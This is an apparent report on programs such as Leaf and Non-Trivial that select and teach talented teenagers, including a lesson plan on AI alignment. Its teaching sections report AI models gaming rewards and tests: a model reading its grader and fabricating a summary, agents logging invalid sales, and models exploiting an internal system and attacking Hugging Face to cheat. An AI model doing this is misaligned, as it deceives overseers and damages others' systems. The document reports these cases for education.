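Many students find it difficult to choose a project. Non-Trivial rewrote three worksheets in 2024 to help them, and students' average rating of their usefulness rose from 6.8 to 7.8 out of 10. But students gave their highest ratings, 8.1 each, to the Discord community and to question sessions with speakers such as the philosopher Peter Singer. As at the camps, they valued contact with other people, even though the program is built around independent research. The projects were uneven in quality. *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* reports that 18 percent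 scored above 8 out of 10 and sets a target of 30 percent for the following year.

A fellowship suits students who already know how to work alone. Leaf and Non-Trivial recommend one to students with a record of academic or competition success who want to pursue their own research, and recommend Leaf's courses to open-minded students who enjoy guided discussion. Students can also do both. After the winter 2026 courses, Leaf referred 43 graduates to Non-Trivial's first stage. Twenty had never applied to Non-Trivial. Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23 but accepted them after they did well at Leaf. Leaf has also tried adding research to its own courses. In 2025 it invited about 1 percent of the original applicants to continue after the course, and they developed 35 project proposals.

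### Student projects and AI agents

AI agents can now search the literature, write and run code, and draft a paper, so a polished project no longer shows that a student can do those things. In 2023, Non-Trivial offered prizes for the projects with the most progress, the most promise and the best presentation. An agent can help with all three, and judges would probably find its help hardest to notice in the presentation.

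Science fairs have responded with explicit rules on AI use. Colorado Science and Engineering Fair's *Use of Generative AI in Research Projects Policy* (2026) lets students use AI to write a project's initial code if they identify the AI-written parts and keep a log of their prompts. They may ask AI which statistical test to use, but must interpret the data themselves. The Regeneron Science Talent Search, a prestigious American contest for high school seniors, has a similar policy. According to Society for Science's *85 Years of Scientific Talent*, finalists may use AI tools, but their analysis, conclusions and writing must be entirely their own.

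These rules are sensible but hard to enforce. In a computational project, much of the analysis is in the code, so a student who lets AI write the code also lets it do some of the analysis. Students can also ask an agent what their results mean and then rewrite the answer in their own words. A log of prompts would reveal this only if it were complete, and judges have no good way to check that it is.

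Judges can still question the student, for example by asking which result would have made them abandon the idea, or by changing one assumption and asking what happens to the conclusion. Students who understood the work should be able to answer even if an agent did the coding, but those who let it make the decisions will struggle. Non-Trivial is fairly well placed to ask such questions because its Fellows have a facilitator throughout the project and present their work at the end. In its 2026 invitation to scorers, Non-Trivial asked for subject expertise but did not mention AI, so scorers would have needed separate guidance on how much AI help was acceptable.

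A complete ban on AI agents would make little sense for a program that trains future researchers, since they will work with agents anyway. Students still need practice in choosing a question and noticing when an answer is wrong, so an organizer could have them do those parts without AI and allow it for the rest. When the purpose is to pick out talented students for a scholarship or a job, the finished paper is now poor evidence by itself. The facilitator's account of how the student worked is probably better evidence. Camps have less of a problem here because some of their activities are physical tasks that an AI agent can't do, such as stringing a zip line between two buildings.

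### School workshops

In a school workshop, a visiting speaker teaches an existing class or club for one or a few sessions. In an hour, the speaker might explain how an AI system can end up pursuing the wrong objective, have students debate an example, take questions and share a link to a course. Students don't have to apply or travel, and a teacher can stay in the room.

A speaker who visits four classes of 25 in a day meets 100 students, slightly more than SPARC, ESPR and PAIR together take in a year. But each student gets only an hour, so all 100 together spend about as much time on the subject as one camper does in ten days. The main advantage of a school workshop is that it includes students who would never have applied to a selective program, often because no one they know has heard of one.

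There is little evidence about what students do after such a visit. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* reports on 63 British teenagers who were interested in effective altruism. About nine of them, or 14 percent, had first heard of it at school, compared with 22 percent through Leaf and 21 percent through friends. Those nine may have heard of it from their own teachers or in a club rather than from a visitor. Because everyone in the sample was already interested, the survey leaves out students who heard about effective altruism at school and soon forgot it.

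A one-hour school workshop is too short to teach much, so the speaker needs to give interested students something to do next, such as a free online course or a club that a teacher has agreed to run. The organizer can then count how many students start it, which is a better test of the workshop than asking the class whether they enjoyed it.

### The formats compared

The camp hours and the workshop row in this table are estimates. The other figures come mostly from the programs and describe 2026 unless the table gives another year.

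| Format | Time per student | Group size | Staffing | Reach | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential camp (SPARC, ESPR, PAIR, Atlas) | Up to about 100 hours in 10 or 11 days | About 30, with 6 to 8 in a SPARC class | About 12 staff for 30 students at ESPR and PAIR | About 30 per camp; 111 in Atlas's five sessions in 2022 | Students have a wonderful time but take little away, and the staff wear themselves out |
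| Online course (Leaf) | About 25 hours in 5 weeks | About 5 on a call (2024) | Part-time facilitators, many of them university students, and a small core staff | 320 to 364 certificates per cohort, plus hundreds of people who finish alone | Students miss calls and fade out |
| Research fellowship (Non-Trivial) | 4 weeks, then 8 more for Fellows; hours depend on the project | One student or a small team | A facilitator for each Fellow or team, with outside experts to score projects | 532 in the first stage, 137 Fellows | The student presents polished work without understanding it |
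| School workshop | One to a few hours | A class or club of about 25 | One speaker, usually with a teacher | Up to about 100 a day | Students do nothing further and forget it |

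## Selecting applicants

Most camps, courses and fellowships have far more applicants than places. Organizers narrow the field when they decide where to advertise, and again when they read applications. Mistakes in advertising are harder to notice, because organizers receive no applications from students who didn't hear about the program.

### Where applicants come from

Leaf's organizers first recruited students in 2021 by contacting about 200 schools. They received about 70 applications and accepted 16 students, all of whom attended. According to *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, they did this with no track record and a basic website with stock images, so other new programs could probably do the same. But when Leaf emailed schools again the next year, it received only 174 applications, and it didn't get more than 1,000 until the TikTok video of early 2024.

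Leaf still advertises through schools. In 2024, a British directory of science activities listed Leaf's *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*. An English grammar school also posted a flyer from Leaf (2026) on its website. The flyer includes praise from four students, each identified by awards such as qualifying for the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high scorers in an earlier round. A capable student who has never entered a contest could reasonably conclude that Leaf is not meant for them.

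Non-Trivial has partnered with competitions, including the International Olympiad in Informatics and the World Schools Debating Championships. This is an efficient way to reach students whose ability has already been tested. SPARC also attracts such students. Three of its roughly 30 students had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Manifund's 2026 appeal. But many schools don't enter or train anyone for these contests.

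The Atlas Fellowship found applicants partly through personal contacts. In 2022 it paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later accepted. One reader of the announcement worried that people would write glowing references for mediocre students, but Atlas replied that nominations were only meant to spread the word and played no part in admissions. The reward still mostly encouraged nominations from people who already knew strong students.

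These channels reach students outside the effective altruism community. Half of Leaf's Finalists in winter 2026 reported no contact with effective altruism, 80,000 Hours or similar sources in the previous three months, and only 6.4 percent had spent more than ten hours on them, according to *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort*.

### The application

Leaf's application takes about 30 minutes and is followed by a puzzle and personality assessment (*Leaf Summer 2026*). Non-Trivial gives applicants 25 minutes for brainteasers and 20 for puzzles (Borderless, *Research Scholars Program*).

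The Atlas Fellowship's application began with a form that took up to an hour, followed by two to five hours of written answers and one or more video interviews (Atlas Fellowship, 2023). Staff looked for intellectual ability, initiative, curiosity and a willingness to change one's mind. They accepted olympiad medals or an SAT score of at least 1500 as signs of ability, but told students without these to try the puzzles anyway. In one puzzle, Aisha is analyzing Brett's genes, Brett is analyzing Carmen's, and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius don't, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. Is anyone with the gene analyzing someone without it? The answer is yes, because if Carmen has the gene, she is analyzing Darius, who doesn't, and if she lacks it, Brett, who has it, is analyzing her.

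Other questions had no right answer. Students quoted in The Perse School's *Atlas Fellowship* had to estimate the population in the year 3000, possibly including digital people, and describe how they would start on an unsolved problem. Interviewers then asked some of them to expand on their written answers.

### What puzzle scores mean

Test makers norm a test by giving it to a sample of people and recording their scores, so they can calculate what share of that group a new test-taker has beaten. Leaf and Non-Trivial compare applicants with adults in general. Leaf's Finalists average the 91st percentile. In 2026, the median student accepted to Non-Trivial's Research Foundations Program scored just below the 99.9th percentile, higher than almost 999 in 1,000 adults.

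Percentiles this high are imprecise. In a sample of 4,000 adults, only four would be above the 99.9th percentile, so one extra correct answer can greatly change a student's rank. Students chosen for high scores have also usually had some luck, and would do slightly worse on a second attempt.

A commenter on McIntyre's first call for applications pointed out that the quiz's synonym questions were much easier for native English speakers, although the fellowship was recruiting across the EU. The quiz also showed applicants their scores at the end, which the commenter thought would encourage students to game the test and speculate about cutoffs, and might make some feel inadequate.

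High scores may also predict less than organizers hope. Clearer Thinking's *Beyond Simple Intelligence Tests* tested 3,691 people on a selection of 62 tasks, from riddles to mental rotation. People who did well on one task tended to do well on nearly all the others, and a single number, which the researchers call IQ, accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in scores. But IQ had a correlation of only 0.18 with how well people said they did their jobs (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.48 among people with an IQ of 92 or below and practically disappeared in the two higher-scoring groups. Personality predicted almost every outcome better than IQ did, though the two were similar at predicting school and college grades.

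These results give little support to choosing a student at the 99.9th percentile over one at the 98th. The evidence is limited, though, because people rated their own job performance, and AI research may reward unusual ability more than ordinary jobs do. Non-Trivial's staff, by contrast, thought they had made a mistake in 2024 by not seeking more top scorers, and aimed to raise the number from 53 to 100 the following year.

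### Altruism, honesty and AI

Leaf says it selects for altruism and honesty as well as talent and initiative, partly through questions about having a positive impact, though applicants know what such questions are for. In *Non-Trivial Questions*, Manolidis (2025) describes a game from that year's Non-Trivial application in which he and four other applicants each submitted a number. Each player's score was their number × (50 − the sum of all five numbers). If everyone picks 5, each scores 5 × (50 − 25) = 125, the highest score all five can get together. But a player who expects the others to pick 5 can pick 15 and score 225, leaving the others with 75 each.

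Manolidis first chose 5 to show his altruism. He then switched to 25 because he thought his calculation for it would show mathematical ability. The calculation in effect assumes that the other four numbers add up to zero, and if all five players had followed it, each would have scored −1,875. Non-Trivial rejected him, though he doesn't know whether this answer was the reason. Both choices were guesses about what the reviewers wanted to see, so neither is good evidence of how selfish he is.

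Records of volunteering are harder to invent, but they depend on free time and knowing someone at a charity. Honesty is easier to check, at least when an applicant has made a factual claim. A teacher can confirm a prize, and an interviewer can ask how a project was done. Leaf (2026) reports that in 2026 Non-Trivial excluded applicants for verified dishonesty for the first time.

Current AI models can solve most short puzzles and write a convincing personal statement, so a take-home test partly measures whether applicants follow the rules on AI use. Non-Trivial's accepted students had a higher median puzzle score in 2026 than in any earlier cohort, even with the exclusions. They may have been stronger, but undetected help from AI would also raise the median.

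Programs for adults also have a problem with applicants misusing AI tools. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026), about 394 applicants took a test of research judgment, and one of the possible results was "Cheated", for people flagged for this misuse.

Organizers should be careful with software that claims to detect AI writing. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest applications, a program with 3,823 honest applicants would accuse 38 of them. A complete ban on AI text can also exclude good ideas. Another of Non-Trivial's 2025 questions asked for up to 140 characters that a human would recognize as human but an AI reviewer would classify as AI-written. Manolidis came up with the idea of a poem that spelled HUMAN in Morse code, and he had an AI write its five lines. The first letter of each word stood for a dot if it was a vowel and a dash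 if it was a consonant.

A better check is to give shortlisted students a few new puzzles on a video call and ask them to explain their reasoning. This takes staff time, but only for students with a real chance of a place.

### How much selection can achieve

Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with some later outcome, such as the quality of a person's research at 25, and that both follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, the top 10 percent score on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one of the mean.) Multiplying by the correlation gives the expected outcome for the admitted group:

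0.3 × 1.75 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations above the average applicant

This gain is useful, since a student with that outcome would be ahead of about 70 percent of applicants. The table gives the gain for other correlations and acceptance rates.

| Correlation with outcome | Admit top 50% | Admit top 10% | Admit top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.33 |

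However, the test misses most of the best applicants. If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, a program that admits the ten highest scorers out of 100 applicants will get about two of the ten who will eventually do best, compared with one if it chose by lottery.

The calculation also concerns how well students do rather than how much the program helps them. If an organizer admits only students who are certain to succeed anyway, the alumni will be impressive, but the program may have made no difference.

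### What the evidence on prediction shows

The best evidence on whether applications predict anything comes from programs for university students and adults. The effective altruism society at the London School of Economics had too many applicants for its introductory discussion course and rejected about 60 percent. It scored written applications for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment, and knowledge of effective altruism. It also held group interviews on Zoom, in which four to six applicants discussed an article, estimated a quantity such as the number of piano tuners in London, and debated a moral trade-off while a facilitator took notes.

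The interviews predicted performance much better than the written scores did. An applicant who did one standard deviation better in the interview later did about 0.74 better in the course's discussions. The written scores for altruism, prospects, open-mindedness and commitment did not predict overall performance. The altruism score did predict whether students took part in the group's other activities, but students with higher scores for open-mindedness and commitment tended to take part less. A commenter suggested that these scores might have measured something else, such as giving in to social pressure.

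The sample was small, and with so many scores to compare, some surprising results are likely to occur by chance. The interview was also very similar to the course, and facilitators judged both. A program built around discussion can reasonably use a group interview, but one built around solitary research should probably ask applicants for a small piece of research. Group interviews also take fairly little time, since 600 shortlisted students would need 120 hour-long sessions at five applicants per session.

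For four cohorts at Yale's effective altruism group, McCurdy and Woodside compared students' interview scores with how involved they later became. The rank correlations were between −0.23 and 0.10, and none were statistically significant. A commenter objected that they had looked only at students who got in. A useful criterion can look useless among people already selected, just as height has little to do with pay among professional basketball players even though teams are right to choose tall players. This objection is weaker for the two spring cohorts, in which the group admitted most of the people it interviewed. The group decided to accept everyone who submitted a complete application, attended the interview, had enough time for the course, and held no views that clearly conflicted with effective altruism.

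The most recent evidence is *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), from MATS, the mentoring program for AI safety researchers. It compares the applications of 55 to 67 fellows in each of three cohorts with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Everything in the application together explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in ratings, and these figures are probably too high, because a model with many variables fits a small sample partly by chance. The paper concludes that applications can at best identify people unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

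A correlation of 0.3 therefore seems like a fair guess for a program for teenagers, though perhaps an optimistic one, because teenagers have shorter records and the outcomes are further in the future.

### Acceptance rates

Acceptance rates mean little without the number of applicants and the program they applied to.

| Program | Applicants | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, 2021 | About 70 | 16 | 23% |
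| Non-Trivial Fellowship, 2024 | Over 10,000 | About 150 | Under 1.5% |
| Non-Trivial Research Foundations, 2026 | 3,823 | 532 | 13.9% |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | 3,901 | About 437 | 11.2% |
| Leaf, summer 2026 | 3,580 | About 483 | 13.5% |

The two Non-Trivial rates are for different levels of the program. In 2024, another 420 students completed the lower level, and counting them would bring that year's rate above 5 percent. Canceled cohorts also lowered the 2024 rate. *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* gives a target of 350 Fellows, which the organization missed because it canceled two of its three cohorts to concentrate on hiring.

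Marketing can also lower a program's acceptance rate without changing who attends. If a program with 100 places and 1,000 applicants makes a popular video that attracts 1,000 more, none of them strong enough to be admitted, its acceptance rate falls from 10 to 5 percent and the same 100 students attend. Non-Trivial, which had a newsletter with more than 110,000 subscribers and offered each Fellow a $500 scholarship, received over 25,000 applications within a year of launching its first fellowship. It cited the number of applications when describing the fellowship as one of the most selective in the world for teenagers. By 2026 it had far fewer applicants but its highest puzzle scores.

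Applicants are valuable to these organizations even if they don't get in. Leaf's winter 2026 application invited students to subscribe to newsletters from six partner organizations, including 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety. This produced about 7,000 subscriptions, which Leaf valued at $32,000 to $75,000. Parents and funders can therefore learn more from what admitted students are like than from how many others applied.

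### Who gets in

Most of Leaf's early students were 16 or 17. Its organizer lowered the minimum age from 16 to 15 after realizing that British students choosing their final school subjects might also benefit. Non-Trivial's 2026 Fellows came from 26 countries.

Of the Fellows Non-Trivial admitted in 2024, 46 percent described their gender as female, non-binary or other. About 14 percent were Black, Hispanic, Native American or of another ethnicity besides Asian or white. The remaining 86 percent were Asian, white or preferred not to say, and the published figures don't separate these groups. The figures also omit family income and type of school, which would better indicate who had a fair chance to apply.

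Non-Trivial reported that about 57 percent of its Fellows go to an Ivy League university or one in the world's top ten. This figure appears to combine 48 Fellows from 2023, of whom 67 percent went to such a university, with 37 from 2024, of whom 43 percent did. Those 85 Fellows are a minority of the program's almost 300 graduates. Many of the others were probably still in high school, and students admitted to these universities may have been more willing to report where they went. Among the 2024 Finalists, four out of 20 went to such a university.

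Non-Trivial's 2024 Fellows had an average SAT score of 1558, slightly above Harvard's 1550, but the average covers only 61 Fellows. Non-Trivial also selects heavily on SAT-like puzzles, while Harvard considers many other things. The comparison shows that Non-Trivial finds students who are good at tests, but it is little evidence of whether they are better students than Harvard's.

Some students have a head start because of their school. Four of Atlas's roughly 100 places in 2022 went to students at the Perse School, a private school in Cambridge, England. Three of them heard about Atlas from the same senior teacher, and the fourth heard from a languages teacher after taking part in a linguistics olympiad. They may all have deserved their places, but similar students elsewhere had no teacher to tell them about the program. Puzzles can help students without awards or connections, but only if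 they have heard of the program. Organizers who want a fairer intake should therefore spend money on reaching more schools before redesigning the test.

Some funders see narrow selection as the purpose of these programs. Open Philanthropy recommended $560,000 over two years for SPARC, hoping to "expand the horizons of some students with extremely high potential". If a handful of people will do most of the useful work on AI risk, finding one of them matters more than admitting a representative group. The bell curve used above would then understate the benefit of a good test.

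But this argument depends on being able to recognize those people at 16. If MATS can't rank its strongest adult applicants, a camp is unlikely to do better with teenagers, and a small intake will exclude most of the people it was meant to find. A camp with 30 beds has to keep its intake small, but an online program can add places cheaply, so for it the same argument favors admitting more students.

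### The students who are turned away

Leaf rejected about 3,100 students in summer 2026. At 30 minutes each, those students spent around 1,550 hours on the first form alone. Applicants get more out of that time if the questions are interesting. Manolidis said he had learned a lot from Non-Trivial's questions even though he didn't get in.

A low published acceptance rate can also put off good candidates. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, the organizers of a fellowship that isn't aimed at teenagers worried that the rate was leading promising people to rule themselves out, and offered a calculator to help them decide whether to apply. One discouraged reader replied that people who are already making as many applications as they can would have to give up another application rather than free time. Teenagers applying to universities are often in that position, which is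 a good reason to keep the first stage short.

Few rejected students finish Leaf's free courses. In summer 2026, 470 people completed a course on their own, equivalent to 15 percent of the applicants Leaf rejected, down from 19 percent in winter. Open access is still worth offering because it costs little.

Yale's group promised a future place to suitable applicants it had no room for, if they applied again. Programs can also use a lottery. The Summer Science Program, an American research program for high school students, reviews applications and then, as part of an evaluation, draws lots among the students who pass and whose parents agree. Staff don't have to claim to know which of two similar applicants is better, and the students who lose the draw form a comparison group. A 16-year-old may also find it easier to hear that they were unlucky than that they weren't good enough.

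Rejected students can also show their ability by taking a course. Non-Trivial accepted 23 students it had previously turned down because they had since done well at Leaf. Organizers could make this a regular route by inviting anyone who finishes an open course to reapply with their coursework and discuss it on a short call.

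## Teaching AI alignment and existential risk to teenagers

Many students admitted to these programs have read almost nothing about AI safety. Instructors have between an afternoon and five weeks to teach it, and programs have divided that time in very different ways.

### What programs have taught

At SPARC in 2016 and 2017, AI researchers taught many of the AI classes. Davey lists "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow" (a software library for building neural networks) with Jacob Steinhardt, and "Optimization" with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Paul Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", and Michael Webb taught "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization". Half of these classes covered how the technology works, which gave students some basis for judging the speculation in the others.

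Atlas made AI an optional subject. In 2023 all students studied epistemic rationality (how to form accurate beliefs), markets, agency, mathematical modeling and integrity. The electives included machine learning and the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Other electives covered game theory, climate change and ending poverty.

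PAIR goes further into the technology. Its *Curriculum* covers information theory, optimization, Bayesian reasoning and transformers, the design behind today's language models. It also includes "some of the ethical and safety aspects" of relations between AI and humans, but a student who mainly wants to discuss AI risk may find PAIR too broad.

Leaf's "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI" focuses on risk. When the course began in February 2024, Leaf offered tutorials and talks by professionals who work on existential risk from AI. Graduates could join a Leaf group taking a course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online. Jamie Harris had put much less work into this curriculum than into Leaf's other courses, yet when Fellows across all the courses rated how likely they were to recommend them, the average was 9.0 out of 10. High ratings therefore may not show that a syllabus is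 good.

Leaf's announcements for 2026 describe the course only briefly, without a week-by-week syllabus. Leaf gives the theme as "steering powerful technology toward good", and *Do you know exceptional high school students?* uses almost the same words. *Help us find and support the world's most talented* lists the autumn cohort's dates as October 12 to November 22, 2026. Organizers who want to see the lessons could look at the free self-paced version.

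Teenagers can also take *The Future of AI Course*, BlueDot Impact's free two-hour introduction, which has no prerequisites. BlueDot says it includes interactive demonstrations of how AI works, and lessons on its risks and why very powerful AI could arrive this decade. BlueDot's main course, *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours, and participants meet in groups of about eight. Its five units cover the race to AGI, what drives progress, pathways to harm, strategies, and how to start contributing. BlueDot mentions no minimum age but designed the course for professionals and for newcomers "serious about making big moves". A keen 16-year-old could probably follow most of it, but the last unit, in which participants choose a focus and plan their next steps, suits someone looking for a job better than someone choosing school subjects.

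### Technical or policy emphasis

Policy courses need some technical content too. A syllabus on AI safety governance by Cecil Abungu covers computers and coding in its first week and AI and deep learning in its second. A student without that background might support a law that requires safety tests but not see how a system could pass them and still be unsafe.

MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers its topics in a useful order. Participants start with neural networks and then look at trends in AI. They next study outer alignment, the problem of writing down an objective that matches what people want, and then inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt that objective. Policy comes later. The course lasts eight weeks and has no homework, so a high school program with less time would have to cut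 a topic. Inner alignment is the best one to cut because it is the hardest to explain without mathematics.

Programs differ in how much mathematics and coding they expect. PAIR wants applicants who can write a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, but says a motivated student can learn enough within days. UCSC Extension's *Explore how AI shapes our world*, a pre-college course in California, has students build a simple language model. BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course requires only a basic understanding of how developers train language models.

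A course meant to attract students interested in policy or philosophy should assume they know percentages and averages but can't code. AI models can write any code that an exercise needs, and supervising them is useful practice. In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), students had to decode a sentence in Morse code with no gaps between the letters. They could guide an AI but not write code, and they handed in the full conversation log. Afterwards they described where their intuition had narrowed the search or led the AI into a dead end. A teenager can do a shorter version in an hour and will learn something about the limits of human oversight.

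### Present harms or future ones

School courses on AI ethics usually begin with problems that already exist. ADAPT Centre's *AI and Ethics Teacher Guide* (2026), for Irish students in the optional Transition Year, opens with six terms, including bias, training data and hallucination. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) describes a course that moves from basic concepts to current uses of AI, with debates and role-plays about regulation. Nearly 180 high school students finished it in its first year, a completion rate of 97.8 percent. The course carried college credit and had teachers in the classroom, which may explain that rate better than its topics do.

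Students have to rely more on the instructor's authority for claims about superintelligence than for claims about present harms, which they can check against systems they have used. On the other hand, a course that spends five weeks on biased hiring software gives students no chance to judge the argument that future systems could be dangerous in a different way.

One solution is to start with a mechanism that causes both kinds of harm. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a system that was trained to find pneumonia in chest scans but learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. It then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Students can discuss what this flaw would mean for a patient today, and what would change if a far more capable system had it.

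### AI alone or beside other causes

Programs that teach only AI have time to cover it in depth. Lens Academy, which offers free courses on the risks of superintelligence, complains in *Superintelligence risk education that scales* that people finish broad introductions unable to explain why alignment is hard. Lens has an interest in saying so, since it offers the alternative. But the complaint is plausible, because a camp that covers AI in one afternoon can do little more than introduce the topic.

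However, a course that covers only AI gives students no basis for concluding that AI is the most important problem, because they haven't studied the others. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* reports that 82.5 percent of students said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted after the courses. Some of these students had spent five weeks on a single field. An AI course can reduce this problem by spending one session on pandemics and nuclear war, in which students ask how likely each is, how bad it would be and what anyone can do about it, as they do for AI.

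### A lesson on a flawed reward

The CoastRunners example is a good first lesson because students can understand the failure without knowing any computer science. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which is short enough to read in class, describes an AI trained to play this boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race but rewarded it for points, so it circled in a lagoon hitting targets and outscored human players by about 20 percent.

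Students learn more if they work out why circling won. These fictional point values reproduce the 20 percent advantage. Each target is worth 10 points. The course has 40 targets and takes two minutes to finish, so racing scores 400 points. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every 7.5 seconds, so in two minutes it makes 16 circuits and scores 16 × 30 = 480 points.

Suppose the game ends after ten minutes, or sooner if the boat finishes or crashes. Students should first guess which strategy will score highest, then fill in the first column of this table. Most will suggest a bonus for finishing, so the second column adds 1,000 points for that. The third column also subtracts 5 points per second.

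| What the boat does | Targets only | With finishing bonus | With bonus and time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races straight to the finish | 400 | 1,400 | 800 |
| Circles for ten minutes | 2,400 | 2,400 | −600 |
| Circles for eight minutes, then races | 2,320 | 3,320 | 320 |
| Crashes after ten seconds | 0 | 0 | −50 |

With the bonus, the boat finishes only after eight minutes of circling. A larger bonus doesn't change this, because the boat collects it either way. The time penalty makes racing the best choice, but only if the bonus is large. With a bonus of 100 points, racing would score −100, which is worse than the −50 for crashing at once.

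Students should then answer these questions, first alone and then in groups of three or four:

1. What did the researchers want, and what did they reward?
2. If you saw only the final scores, how well would you think the training had gone?
3. Why does the finishing bonus fail, and when does the time penalty fail?
4. What could the researchers do besides rewriting the reward?
5. What else would have to be true before a mistake like this could endanger thousands of people?

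The second question often surprises people, since a score above the human average looks like a success. For the fourth, OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players, asking people to rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it learns the usual goal of racing games. Students may notice on their own that a program trained on games where leaving the road carries little penalty may treat leaving the road as harmless where it matters. For the fifth question, good answers mention a more capable system, access to something important, and people who don't notice or can't intervene. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) has further questions on the same example, including how to detect such failures in systems already in use.

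Some students will probably think that the boat rebelled. But it had no concept of a race. It tried many actions, and training strengthened the ones that earned points. Research on newer systems fits this explanation better than malice. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave AI models programming problems and found much more cheating when the problem was ambiguous or the tests contradicted it. Teachers can ask a student who suspects malice why a badly written test would make the AI more malicious.

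Once they drop that idea, students often conclude that the researchers should simply have told the system not to cheat. The boat couldn't read instructions, but language models can, so this is reasonable to try. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR in which a model given the original instructions gamed the task in 80 percent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure at 80 percent, and asking the model to use only methods the designer probably intended raised it to 95 percent. Teachers can have students guess these numbers before seeing them. They can also encourage students to ask how many attempts there were, since with only 20 per instruction, the rise from 80 to 95 percent would be three attempts.

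Instructions do help in other settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that when a model was told not to exploit specific features of a task, it did so much less often, but still sometimes. The paper also has good modern counterparts to the boat. In one task, an AI sales agent can't reach its quota with valid sales but can log invalid ones, such as a colleague's. In another, an AI model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the code that would score its work, saw that the code checked only the format, and made up a summary.

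A teacher who has explained that the boat didn't know any better shouldn't say the same about these models. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), METR found that models sometimes show awareness that their behavior isn't what the user wants. Students will probably want to argue about whether such a model understands the way a person does, which is a separate question.

### An illustrative five-week plan

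No known program uses the following plan. It assumes about five hours a week, a weekly small-group discussion, and no coding experience.

| Week | Aim | Activity | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand how a language model learns from text | Count which words follow which on a printed page, then use the counts to write new sentences | Explain why a model can produce a fluent false statement, without using "knows" or "wants" |
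| 2 | Distinguish a reward from its purpose | Work through the boat lesson | Identify the reward, the purpose and the gap between them in a new case, such as the pneumonia scans |
| 3 | Understand the best cases for and against high existential risk | Prepare one side in pairs, then swap and argue the other | Write the case you find less convincing so that its supporters would accept it |
| 4 | Read new evidence critically | Predict the results of a 2026 experiment, then compare them with the real ones | State what the researchers tested, on which models, and one conclusion that does not follow |
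| 5 | Decide what, if anything, people should do | Role-play a hearing on a proposed AI law, with a developer, a skeptic, a safety researcher and a patient group | Write a one-page recommendation and say what evidence would change it |

In the first week, students also write down their definition of AI safety and their rough probability of an AI catastrophe this century. They return to both in week 5, as the students in *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* did with their definitions of ethical AI. The instructor should promise not to grade students on whether their probability rises or falls. Some students find week 3 upsetting, so it helps to have the discussion well before the end of a call.

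In the third week, students need to see that high estimates of existential risk depend on several claims. One version of the argument has four: AI becomes capable enough to overpower people, it pursues harmful goals, its developers fail to correct it in time, and nobody else contains the damage. If a student gives each claim a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 41 percent, and at 20 percent each, it is less than 0.2 percent.

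Skeptics have good reasons for choosing low numbers. Intelligence alone doesn't give an AI system control of factories, armies or power grids. Companies and governments take years to reorganize around a new technology, which gives people time to find faults while the stakes are still small. Developers also lose customers when their products cheat, and they can use some AI systems to monitor others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make many of these points in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which would be a good reading for the week.

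Those who expect a higher risk reply that almost any prediction looks unlikely when divided into enough steps. They also doubt that developers will catch problems early. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months before a crash alerted the company in July 2026. Soon afterwards the models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on tests. A skeptic can answer that companies have long experience with security breaches like this one, and that OpenAI and outside investigators studied it afterwards. Both sides can use the incident, so it works well in the debate.

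The experiment for week 4 comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, published in May 2026. They tested whether reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems such as mathematics and coding, makes it more likely to exploit flawed instructions in other situations. They note that nobody had yet shown that this happens in general, so a course written a year earlier couldn't have included the result. They compared four pairs of models from before and after this training. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent, and rose far more in coding tasks than elsewhere.

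These are relative increases, and students should work out why that matters. A rise of 170 percent could mean going from 1 percent of attempts to 2.7 percent, or from 20 percent to 54. The researchers also built their tasks to provide an opportunity to cheat, so the results don't measure how often a model cheats in everyday use. Rates vary widely between tasks, so students should report more than one figure. *Every Model Cheats* reports that in METR's tests, leading models exploited the scoring in 0.7 percent of runs on a general set of tasks but in over 30 percent on research engineering.

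### How courses go wrong

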